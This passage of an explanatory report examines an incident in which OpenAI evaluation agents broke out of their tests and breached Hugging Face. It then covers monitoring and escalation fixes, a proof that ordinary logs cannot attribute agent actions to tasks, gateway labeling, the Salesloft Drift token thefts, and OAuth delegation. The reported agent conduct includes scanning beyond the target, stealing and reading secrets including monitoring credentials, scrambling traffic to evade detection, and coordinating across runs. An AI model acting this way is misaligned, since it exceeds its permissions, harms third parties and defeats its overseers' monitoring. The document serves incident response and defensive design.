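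The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, partly by luck. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where the agents had stored files, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that OpenAI realized from this reply that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account.

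Each company had held part of the answer for days. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it did not know which model was behind the intrusion, but that the agents seemed to run on software built for security research. Only eleven days earlier, OpenAI had dealt with agents from a security test compromising a server. The connection was harder to see then than it is now, because the disclosure did not name OpenAI and many other organizations run such software. Still, OpenAI first asked whether it was a victim, when searching its own recent test runs might have been more useful.

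### Delays of 55, 22 and 9 days

The dates give three intervals, each of which illustrates a failure at a different step between an action and someone's understanding of it.

| Interval | Length | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, observed internet access, to 20 July, connection to Hugging Face | 5 + 30 + 20 = 55 days | Collect |
| 27 June, first alert, to 19 July, the alert that led to the connection | 3 + 19 = 22 days | Judge |
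| 11 July, intrusion, to 20 July, connection | 9 days | Flag |

The intervals overlap, so they should not be added together. Assigning each interval to a single step is also somewhat simplified, because more than one thing went wrong during the two longer ones.

The 55-day delay was mainly a collection problem. The internal team's observation in May was a record of a kind, but it never reached the place where responders would look for it. A SIEM would not have fixed this unless somebody had entered the observation. The figure is approximate because OpenAI dates the observation only to around 26 May, and it measures how long a warning went without being understood, not how long a single intrusion went unseen. The agents that used Hugging Face accounts on 26 May were doing unrelated research, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting that activity to the July intrusion. But the model mainly responsible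 for the intrusion had gone through training while the message board and internet access were available, so a prompt investigation in May could have changed more than one test run.

During the 22 days, the problem was that people underestimated what the scan meant. The tool had recorded it and raised an alert, and people had attributed it to the right evaluation. On 5 July, the responders recognized that the server was seriously compromised, but they still treated it as a problem with one server.

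Most of the 9-day delay came from a failure to flag the activity. Eight days passed before any alert, and OpenAI then needed about one more day to attribute the activity. Records of the agents' reasoning and actions existed, and OpenAI later reviewed them in detail. At the time, however, OpenAI focused its monitoring of model reasoning on coding agents used by its own staff and gave less attention to research jobs like these.

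The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, the alert would not have fired, and OpenAI might have learned of its role in the intrusion only when Hugging Face traced the server name.

On the last day, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. At 14:43, according to OpenAI's table of events, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

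### Low-severity alerts at Hugging Face

Hugging Face understood the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI did. The first confirmed disclosure of data from one of its production machines came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Saturday. The last agent action that it recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, after its security team had cut off network access. Somebody had therefore judged the activity to be an intrusion within

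2 days + 9 hours 36 minutes ≈ 58 hours.

It had an advantage, because the agents were strangers on its systems. Nobody there could mistake them for a test that was going well.

A language model helped Hugging Face discover the compromise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security telemetry, and the connection between several of those signals revealed what had happened.

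The company's fuller technical timeline, published on 27 July, is less flattering. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of monitoring, including the SIEM, had produced signals, but their severity was not raised as it should have been, so the signals were not connected while the agents were at work. This seems to conflict with the first disclosure, which credited model-assisted triage. Both accounts can be right if the triage system received many of the signals over the weekend but did not connect them until Monday.

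Most of the agents' attempts failed, which made the signals harder to rank. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company as saying that its defenders had to connect thousands of weak events while the agents kept trying new routes. Rob Lee, a former chief of research at SANS, co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance. In his summary for SANS, he says that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation.

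A little arithmetic shows why combining weak alerts can help so much. Suppose the odds of an intrusion on a given day are 1 to 1,000, and a certain kind of alert is three times as likely during an intrusion as on an ordinary day. One such alert raises the odds to 3 to 1,000, or about 0.3%, and no sensible team would wake anybody for that. Five independent alerts of this strength raise them to

3⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 243 ÷ 1,000,

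which is a probability of about 20%. Few teams would ignore that over a weekend. Real alerts are seldom independent, because one software update can set off five of them at once, so the true gain is smaller. A system that combines alerts has to know which ones tend to occur together for harmless reasons.

More detection rules might have added little, since Elastic says its existing rules already cover the kinds of behavior involved. Hugging Face has changed its paging so that a high-severity signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That should help with the next weekend intrusion, provided the system rates the signal as high-severity.

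### How Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions

Hugging Face did not learn everything the agents had done just by cutting them off. Schneier (2026) quotes the company's explanation in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. While stopping the intrusion, its team retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The team matched those logs with the platform's records and recovered about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

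The daily totals add up to 17,613, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They were very uneven:

| Day in July | Actions recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 | 1,130 | 6% |

More than a quarter of the actions came on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems, so the company's own production logs could hardly have covered those actions. Without the logs from the outside machine, Hugging Face would have known much less about how the intrusion began.

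At one minute per action, a person would need about 294 hours to read the whole list once, before decoding anything or comparing it with other logs. Hugging Face gave most of this work to language models and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests to analyze attack commands because these look much like requests to carry out an attack. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

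According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic. The team found the other three quarters once it could decode that traffic. A company that had stopped after the simple search would have left most of the stolen credentials in use.

Model-assisted reconstruction also has limits. SANS describes logs full of the agents' monologues and code from the security test that responders could not distinguish from real intrusion tools. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, which was expensive but spared the team from having to decide which traces were real. The 17,600 figure covers only the actions the team could recover. OpenAI's report a month later gave compatible dates for the main events, which is some confirmation, though the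 two companies had shared information by then.

### OpenAI's new monitoring and escalation rules

OpenAI's announced changes address each of the steps that failed. It is setting a common minimum of monitoring for identities, networks and administrative actions across its research systems, and adding sensors on the machines, to record and collect more. It is placing decoys that no legitimate job should touch, and running automatic checks that its controls still work, to flag problems sooner. It is also extending its use of models that read the agents' reasoning and actions. By 18 November this monitoring covered all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

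OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its reasoning monitors flag something worrying. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

On 27 June, on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to let it continue. On 19 July, the same limits would have required a pause by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that OpenAI would apply the rule to an alert from its cybersecurity tool and that responders could stop the tests at once. OpenAI is building tools to stop evaluations quickly by type of job, agent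 or test.

A separate framework will define which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents or between runs. It will also name the teams that must take part and who may decide to pause. This could prevent a repeat of late May, when a team saw relevant behavior but the response leaders did not learn of it. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies. An observation that doesn't clearly belong to either of two departments can easily reach neither. In a company that uses agents but doesn't develop them, the same could happen between the IT help desk and the security team.

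OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of model reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved the monitors for its later review with hindsight about this incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the estimate partly reflects testing on familiar material, the same problem as with Canale and Soulis' perfect score. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate with the estimate. A page would have helped only if the recipient had acted on it, which did not happen in June.

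Outside critics judged the response more harshly than the missing sensors. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams objects that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". That is strong wording, given that the team rebuilt the server and blocked the flaw it had found, but his main point holds up. Agents had just compromised this server, so the threshold for raising an alarm about unusual events should have been much lower there than elsewhere.

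OpenAI itself writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS quotes the sentence with "should", which would admit rather more.

### The cost of stopping on weak signals

A pause has a cost, and most weak signals come to nothing. Let *c* be the cost of a pause, *h* the harm from letting the activity continue if the signal is real, *p* the probability that it is real, and *q* the probability that a pause would lead to the harm being prevented. Pausing is worthwhile when

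*p* × *q* × *h* > *c*, or *p* > *c* ÷ (*q* × *h*).

The incident gives a rough idea of *h*. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Suppose a precautionary pause in June would have cost one day of testing and had an even chance of revealing the wider pattern. Counting only time lost at OpenAI, the threshold is

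1 ÷ (0.5 × 14) ≈ 14%.

A signal with a one-in-seven chance of being real would therefore have justified the pause. The true threshold was probably much lower, because a day of paused training is a bigger loss than a day of one paused test. The calculation also leaves out Hugging Face's rebuilding work and the delay to OpenAI's next model, Astra, reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

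The value of *q* matters because OpenAI did stop once. It took the server offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the intrusion still followed. A pause gives people time to understand what happened, but they may use it to repair one flaw and start again. Restarting should depend on an answer to a specific question, such as how the agents had been sharing what they learned, and someone should ask the teams who run the agents what they have already seen.

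Pauses also add up. For illustration, if OpenAI's monitors produced 20 severe alerts a week and staff could dismiss 90% of them within half an hour, the other two would each cause a pause. At four hours per pause, the affected jobs would lose a full working day every week. Under such a rule, researchers would soon press the on-call staff to dismiss alerts faster. That pressure seems to have existed already. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about inadequate monitoring during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time.

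It is therefore better to set the thresholds before an alert arrives. IANS recommends deciding in advance when scanning, unauthorized access, credential use or an attempt to bypass a control becomes an incident, and how to respond. By that standard, both the internet access in May and the scan in June would have counted as incidents. In a security test, where some scanning is part of the assignment, the threshold has to depend on the target, so that scanning the company's own network counts as an incident but scanning the practice machine does not. According to SANS, the Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem adds that each agent should have a named human owner and that somebody should have authority to shut it down without asking first.

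Stopping an employee's agent usually disrupts an ordinary company less than stopping a large evaluation would have disrupted OpenAI, since the employee can restart a task like a sales summary later. The disruption is greater when the agent works through her own browser session, because ending the session also logs her out. A responder with weak evidence of a problem will hesitate to do that while she is working. If the agent has a separate token, the responder can revoke it without logging her out, then ask her what she had wanted the agent to do.

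## A proof that ordinary logs cannot sort actions by the task they belong to

An investigator may know that an employee's agent opened a file but not which of the employee's requests led to it. Suppose the employee asks for the quarterly sales summary at 10:00 and asks the same agent to prepare a pay review at 10:02. At 10:04 the agent opens a salary file. Opening that file is normal for the pay review but a problem for the sales summary, and the log entry would look the same in both cases.

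In June 2026, Mishra and Sharad published a proof that ordinary logs can't show which task an action belongs to, in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. They also propose recording the missing information with a gateway, a program placed between agents and the tools they call. Both work for a company that sells log software, so they have an interest in customers recording more, but the proof is short enough for readers to check.

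### The proof

Mishra and Sharad start with what ordinary telemetry can contain:

- E, the set of events, such as file reads and messages
- C, the causal links, which are pairs of events in which one led to the other
- A, the attributes of each event, such as the user, action, file, outcome and time

They then add D, the set of delegations. A delegation in their sense is one grant of authority from a person to an agent, which in an office is usually one task. The relation R assigns events to tasks: it contains the pair (d, e) if event e happened under task d. An investigator wants to know R, but ordinary logs don't record it. The step from what happened to what the log contains is therefore a function F that drops D and R:

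F(E, C, A, D, R) = (E, C, A).

According to Proposition 2.1, nobody can uniquely recover R, the assignment of events to tasks, from E, C and A. Proving this requires two different assignments that produce the same log.

Take any log with at least two events, and two tasks, d₁ and d₂. Choose two different groups of events, S and S′, neither of which is empty or contains every event. In one scenario, the events in S belong to d₁ and all others to d₂. In the other, the events in S′ belong to d₁ and all others to d₂. Call the two assignments R and R′. They differ because S and S′ differ. But F drops the assignment, so

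F(E, C, A, D, R) = (E, C, A) = F(E, C, A, D, R′).

The log is the same in both scenarios, so someone who has only the log can't tell them apart, even with a better search tool.

### Six events, 62 assignments

One example in the paper has six events across Google Drive, Slack and Confluence, a wiki for company documents. Each event could belong to either of two tasks, which gives 2⁶ = 64 assignments. Two of these leave one task with no events at all. If each task was used at least once,

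2⁶ − 2 = 62

assignments remain.

Half of the 62 possibilities repeat the other half with the task names swapped, so an investigator who only wants to know which events belong together has 31 to consider. If she also doesn't know how many tasks there were, there are 203 ways to group the six events, from a single task to six separate ones.

The proof allows any event to belong to any task, whatever its attributes, but in practice attributes rule out many of the possible splits. Suppose three of the six events are under one employee's account and three are under another's, and each of the two tasks belongs to a different employee. Then only one split is possible. Ordinary logs can therefore separate the work of different people quite well. The proof matters most when one person gives the same agent overlapping tasks.

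### Trace and session identifiers

Many systems already attach a trace identifier, which follows a request from one service to another. The proof still applies to these systems, because C already includes the links that trace identifiers provide.

In a second example from the paper, one user's agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft summary there and writes a report, all within a short time. Each of the five actions has its own trace. Grouping them by trace gives five tasks, by application two, and by time one, and the log is compatible with all three results.

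A trace links actions by cause and effect, but the task an action belongs to depends on the authority behind it. An agent can make several independent calls for the same task, each with a new trace. A single trace can also include work for two tasks, such as when a background program handles several requests in one batch.

Session identifiers have a similar problem. A session is too broad if the employee asks for the sales summary and the pay review in one conversation, and too narrow if the agent passes part of the work to a second agent with its own session. Mishra and Sharad object that a session identifier alone doesn't record how the second agent's work relates to the first. Session identifiers work well enough if the employee starts a new session for each task and the agent stays within it.

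### How the gateway labels each call

In the proposed design, the gateway creates an identifier for the task and links it to the employee's authenticated account and the time. When the agent requests a sales file, the request passes through the gateway, which records the tool, the operation, the outcome and the task's identifier.

The gateway then translates the operation into a common vocabulary. "Get", "download" and "readFile" all become "read", while adding a member or creating a link becomes "share". This lets an analyst search several applications with one query. The gateway translates by fixed rules and doesn't need to read prompts or file contents. Finally, it sends the record to the company's log system.

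For one file read in the sales summary, the main fields would be as follows.

| Field | Required? | Content in this example |
|---|---|---|
| time | Yes | 10:04:07 |
| event_id | Yes | A unique identifier for this record |
| delegation_id | Yes | The sales-summary task |
| principal.user_id | Yes | The employee |
| agent.agent_id | Yes | Her agent |
| tool.name | Yes | Drive |
| action.semantic | Yes | Read |
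| delegation_parent_id | No | The task that started this one, if any |
| resource.id | No | The file's ID |
| resource.sensitivity_label | No | Confidential |
| trace.trace_id | No | The trace, if there is one |

A record with only the required fields would show that the agent read something in Drive for the sales summary, but not which file. A company that wants to investigate file access should also require the file's ID.

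The parent field records which task gave rise to which. If the agent has a second agent read the files, the second agent's work can have its own identifier, with the sales summary as its parent. A search for the sales summary and its descendants then returns both agents' work, if the gateway recorded the handover.

Mishra and Sharad want the gateway, rather than the agent, to create or validate the identifiers, because a faulty agent could file its actions under the wrong task. The gateway treats any labels from the agent as hints. If it has no identifier for a call, it marks the record as unbound instead of inferring one.

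Deciding where a task ends is harder. A gateway that doesn't read prompts can't detect on its own whether the employee's next message continues the sales summary or starts something new. Either the agent's software has to signal the change, or she has to start a new task herself. If the pay review runs under the sales summary's identifier, the log will mix the two again, and the wrong label will look authoritative.

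With correct labels, software could also detect when a task grows. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales data, searches customer records, opens a table of employee pay, and shares a breakdown in a broad Slack channel. A rule could compare the task's early actions with its later ones and alert when the agent first opens a sensitive file or shares something without new approval. Mishra and Sharad only sketch this detector. Many harmless tasks also grow, so its usefulness would depend on its false-alarm rate.

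### The simulation

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to see how badly existing methods do. The simulation covered three kinds of work: reading from several tools in parallel, starting other agents, and tasks with many retries. In it, 10–40% of users had overlapping tasks, and 60–80% of events carried trace identifiers.

They compared three ways of grouping events without task labels. The first grouped events by trace, or by a session or task identifier where there was no trace. The second grouped events that fell within a window of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or two minutes, and they reported the best window for each kind of work. The third, a combined method, merged trace and session groups by time, user, agent and tool, which is roughly how analysts use a SIEM.

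Recall is the share of a task's events that a method finds. If E\*(d) is the set of events that really belong to task d, and Ê(d) is the set that the method assigns to it, then

recall(d) = |E\*(d) ∩ Ê(d)| ÷ |E\*(d)|.

Ambiguity is meant to count the groupings compatible with the log. The table gives medians, with the 5th percentile of recall in brackets.

| Work | Measure | Traces | Time window | Combined |
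|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Parallel reads | Recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Several agents | Ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Several agents | Recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retries | Ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| Retries | Recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

The paper's text and results table differ on two of these figures. The text attributes the 10,856 groupings to the trace method and the 0.79 recall to the combined method, but the table lists both under the time window. The figures here follow the table, which also fits better with the simulation with several agents. Each task in that simulation happened to produce one connected trace, so the trace method was unlikely to produce thousands of groupings.

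The trace method did very poorly on parallel reads because a typical task was split into 35 unconnected pieces. Its ambiguity was 1, meaning it gave a single answer, but that answer was wrong and included only 6% of such a task's events.

The combined method's perfect recall is also less impressive than it looks, because recall rewards lumping everything together. Suppose a method puts 1,000 tasks of 100 events each into a single group. It finds every event of every task, so its recall is 1. Its precision, the share of events in the group that belong to the task in question, is

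100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1%.

Mishra and Sharad don't report precision. The combined method's high ambiguity suggests that it mixed many tasks together, but the ambiguity figures are hard to interpret. Under the proof's way of counting, 14 events and two tasks already allow 16,382 assignments. The simulation must have counted something narrower, because its figure for the time-window method is only 10,856 on a far larger log.

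The gateway scored 1 on both measures for the calls that passed through it. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this score was guaranteed, because they judged every method against the gateway's own labels. The result shows how useful correct labels would be, but not that a real gateway would assign them correctly.

The restriction to covered calls matters too. In the simulation, each call had an 80% chance of passing through the gateway. The probability that it recorded all of a 20-event task is therefore

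0.8²⁰ ≈ 1%.

A smaller test with real tool calls used 95% coverage. At that level, only about 36% of tasks would have a complete record, even though average recall was high.

### How often the label is missing

The proof assumes that no field in the log shows which task an event belongs to. Whether that is true depends on the service.

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes fields that mark the actor as an agent, identify the agent's session, and identify the person who started it. For a coding task that stays within one session, the session identifier is practically a task label, but it doesn't help an investigator connect the code change to a Slack message or a file in Drive.

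Amazon's cloud service, AWS, marks each call that passes through an MCP server it manages and names the server. These marks help separate agents' calls from people's, but two tasks that use the same server get the same marks. For agents that connect through OAuth, AWS also records the sign-in session behind each call, but every task since that sign-in may share the session. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent's cloud credential doesn't encode which user task justifies a call.

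The prompt identifier in Claude Cowork's telemetry comes closer to a task label, but the connected applications don't log it.

A common standard could carry such labels between products. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI now cover agents, workflows and MCP calls, but they are still in "Development" status, according to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026). Standard agent telemetry also has no field that ties a step to a party that signed for it, and no proof that the record is complete, according to *AUDITA* (2026). *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes carrying task lineage through existing trace mechanisms, so that companies would not need a separate system.

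The proof applies to most investigations that cross several applications, but to fewer of those within one service. A company can test its own logs by giving an agent two overlapping tasks that use the same applications. If no field in the resulting entries shows which task each entry belongs to, the proof applies to those logs.

### Guessing the task anyway

An analyst who can't prove which task an event belonged to may still make a good guess. Researchers in process mining, who study how businesses work from their event logs, have long worked with logs that lack case numbers. *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization* (Bayomie, Di Ciccio and Mendling, 2022) describes a program that searches for the most plausible grouping. The user supplies a model of the usual steps, along with rules about the data, such as a rule that the same employee handles certain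 steps of a case.

The share of cases the program reconstructed exactly fell by around 19% when the log grew from 100 to 1,000 cases, and by around 18% when many more cases overlapped. Giving the program rules about the data raised that share by 28% on average across real logs, while adding three wrong rules lowered it by only about 5%. With ten rules, the program took 13 hours to process a log of 714,198 events, which is too long for an urgent investigation.

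Agents are a harder case because they may carry out the same request in different steps each time, so there is no reliable model of the usual process to compare the log with. Rules such as "a task belongs to one user" would still narrow down which task an action belongs to. A guess based on such rules is useful as a lead, but a company shouldn't discipline an employee because of it.

Language models that sort alerts may not recognize when the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested five models on pairs of records that looked identical but had faults starting at different steps. The correct response was to say that the evidence didn't determine where the fault started. Telling the models to check whether the evidence was sufficient reduced unsupported answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points in three of them. The other two still named a single starting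 step every time.

Zhu and Pu tested whether models could identify the step where a fault began, rather than the task behind an action, but the missing information has a similar effect. When records contained only fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, the models detected almost every failure but identified the right step at most 0.5% of the time. With full records, they identified it 33.8% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu generated all the records artificially and chose the OpenTelemetry fields conservatively, so models may do somewhat better with real logs.

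Links between records also help to identify the responsible agent. In *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), they raised the F1 score for this from 29.7% to 95.5%. F1 combines recall with precision, so lumping everything together would not have produced the higher score.

### Measuring attribution

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that a company could apply to its logs. Both concern the chain of responsibility from the program that carried out an action back to the person who asked for it. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which the log contains the whole chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links that an investigator can recover, counting from the program.

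Suppose each of ten actions has four links: a Drive connector, a second agent, the main agent and the employee. If the log gives all four links for three actions and only the connector for the other seven, completeness is 30% and the average depth is

(3 × 4 + 7 × 1) ÷ 10 = 1.9.

The count starts from the program, so a log that names the employee but leaves out the agent has a depth of zero. The employee's name is correct and useful, but the zero shows that nobody can tell from the log what carried out the action.

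A log could score perfectly on both measures and still have the problem in the proof. The sales summary and the pay review have the same chain because the same employee gave both to the same agent, so the log wouldn't show which task the agent was doing when it opened the salary file. A company should also measure precision and recall by task, using test tasks whose events it knows.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant record, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent broke the rule. For example, a company might forbid agents to post in a broad channel during any task in which they have read salary data. Without a task label, a log of every read and post may still not show a violation. Later analysis can't restore a field that left no trace, which is a strong reason to attach the label at the time of the call.

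### The cost of the labels

In the smaller test, which produced about 70,000 events, Mishra and Sharad's labels and related fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes, or by 247 bytes. For a million events a day, the full records take up

1,000,000 × 588 bytes = 588 MB per day,

or about 215 GB a year. The added fields account for about 90 GB of that. Search indexes and backup copies would increase these figures, while compression would reduce them.

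At an illustrative SIEM price of $3 per gigabyte, a year of records would cost about $640, including about $270 for the added fields. The cost grows with the number of events. The simulation's settings range from 4 million to a billion events a day, and a billion a day would cost about $640,000 a year at the same price. Full-content records can be much larger. GitHub limits each streamed record to 1 MB, about 1,700 times the size of a labeled event.

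In a small local test, the labels added at most 0.29 milliseconds of gateway processing time to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect higher overhead in production. For a different gateway, Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 14.7 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, including the round trip to the gateway. At the median delay, a task with 300 calls would take about 2.5 seconds longer. Few employees would notice, since a model often needs a second or more for each reply.

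That other gateway also checks calls against a company's rules and can block them, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a million harmless calls a day would produce 12,000 false alarms. The figures come from evaluators who include some of the gateway's builders, and even this gateway recorded the immediate actor more reliably than the full chain. Mishra and Sharad's gateway only observes calls, so it doesn't interrupt legitimate work, but it can't prevent harm.

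The labels mainly reduce analysts' work. Mishra and Sharad counted the operations, such as joining two logs or matching user names, needed to reconstruct a task across several applications. Labels cut the count from between six and nine to one or two. For a search for sensitive reads followed by external sharing, the count fell from between eight and fourteen to two or three. The searches took about as long to run with labels as without. Mishra and Sharad did not time analysts, so it is unclear how much the labels would shorten detection delay.

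The gateway's records intrude less on privacy than full transcripts because the gateway need not store prompts or file contents. But they still show in detail what an employee asked software to work on, and when. File names alone can reveal a disciplinary case or an illness.

### Calls that miss the gateway

The gateway can label only the calls that pass through it. An agent that clicks through web pages in the employee's browser may make no separate tool calls for the gateway to intercept. When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the company can use its own gateway only if the vendor routes the agent's calls through it.

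For agents on its own systems, a company can build the gateway into the agent's software or run it as a separate program and use network rules to send all agent traffic through it. The built-in gateway is easier to install, but the separate program gives better coverage. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome controls push employees toward agents the company doesn't know about. The approved route therefore has to be easier to use than the alternatives.

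Mishra and Sharad suggest comparing the tools an agent is supposed to use with those that appear in the gateway's records. A missing tool can mean the records have a gap, but the agent may not have needed that tool that day. The log of the service the agent calls is a better check. If Drive's log lists twelve reads by the agent's application and the gateway recorded nine, three reads bypassed the gateway. This works only if Drive's log identifies the application that made each read.

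A gateway that handles every call can also stop every agent when it fails. If it is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year. During those hours, a company can either stop its agents or let them continue without the gateway, which at a million events a day would leave about 365,000 events a year without labels. A reasonable compromise is to let agents go on reading ordinary files but hold back any action that shares, deletes or pays. This requires a second control that works while the gateway is down.

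A faulty or compromised gateway could mislabel everything it records. Mishra and Sharad leave a compromised gateway out of their analysis and recommend isolating it and storing its records so that later changes are detectable. Nian and colleagues describe such storage, in which each record is digitally signed and cryptographically linked to the one before it. This protects records from later tampering but does not correct labels that were wrong when they were recorded.

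Labels are also much less useful when a task involves another company's agent. If the employee's agent asks a supplier's agent to check an order, the supplier logs what its own agent does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how each organization keeps its own records, which can't be joined without shared infrastructure. The company's log would show that its agent sent the request as part of a particular task, but not which files the supplier's agent opened to answer it.

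## Giving the agent its own identity beside the user's

A task label records what an agent did with its access, but the credential determines what that access allows and who can use it. In August 2025, intruders used stolen access tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. The tokens came from Drift, an AI chatbot made by the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales records.

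### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Google's investigators dated the thefts from 8 August or earlier to at least 18 August. One of them, Austin Larsen, said over 700 organizations were potentially affected, according to CyberScoop. Salesloft later confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. If the intruders took the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked at least 39 days later.

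Customers learned of the problem in stages.

| Date in August 2025 | What customers were told | Days after the first known theft |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Drift has a security issue, and they should reconnect it to Salesforce | 12 |
| 26 | Intruders have used Drift's tokens to take Salesforce data | 18 |
| 28 | Every token connected to Drift may be compromised | 20 |

Salesloft did not mention stolen tokens in its 20 August alert, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out. A customer who followed the alert would have replaced the Salesforce token but had little reason to search old logs for theft. Google updated its own post, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), with a warning on 28 August. It confirmed that the intruders also had tokens for Drift's email connection, so customers who had replaced only the Salesforce token still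 had work to do.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, and they and Google notified affected customers, according to OffSeq's copy of Google's post, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The intruders had deleted some of their query jobs, but the logs remained available to investigators, according to TheNote's summary of the post, published under the same title. The thefts were probably hard to flag at the time because Drift was an approved application that customers expected to read their Salesforce data.

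The weakness here was the chatbot's grant, which let anyone holding the token read a lot of data for a long time. The chatbot itself did not misbehave. Adding the agent's name to the token would not have exposed the intruders, since Drift would have appeared in the log either way. Narrower permissions would have limited what they could copy. Another defense is to tie the token to a cryptographic key that the application keeps, so that a copied token fails without the key. South describes such tokens as part of a security profile for bank transfers and other high-stakes transactions. They would help less if the intruders could steal the key from the same place as the token.

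### A token with two names

South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation proposes replacing impersonation with delegation, so that a service can tell the agent from the employee. OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) is one established way to do this.

In the earlier sales-summary example, the exchange could work as follows. The employee signs in and approves the agent, whose software receives a token that represents her. The agent also has a credential of its own. It sends both to the company's authorization server and asks for a token to read sales files. The server checks that both are valid and that this agent may act for this employee, then issues a new token. Simplified, its contents might be:

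```
{
  "iss":   "company-sign-in",
  "aud":   "file-service",
  "sub":   "employee-204",
  "act":   { "sub": "sales-agent-17" },
  "scope": "sales-files.read",
  "exp":   "10:10"
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the employee whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. The "scope" field lists what the token permits, and "exp" gives its expiration time. The server signs the token, so the agent can't replace its own name with another without invalidating the signature.

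With an ordinary user token, the file service might write this log entry:

```
10:04:07  user=employee-204  action=read  file=Q3-north
```

With the new token, it could write:

```
10:04:07  user=employee-204  actor=sales-agent-17  action=read  file=Q3-north
```

The service can still apply the employee's own permissions, because "sub" has not changed. The security team can search for everything that sales-agent-17 did, or for everything done under the employee's account without an agent. The second entry doesn't show which of her requests led to the read. Linking the two still requires a task label.

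If every copy of an assistant has the same actor name in the new field, the log shows which product the employee used but not which of her agents acted. South argues that a useful agent identity would include the specific instance and its model, provider and version. The version would help the team find the work of agents affected by a faulty update.

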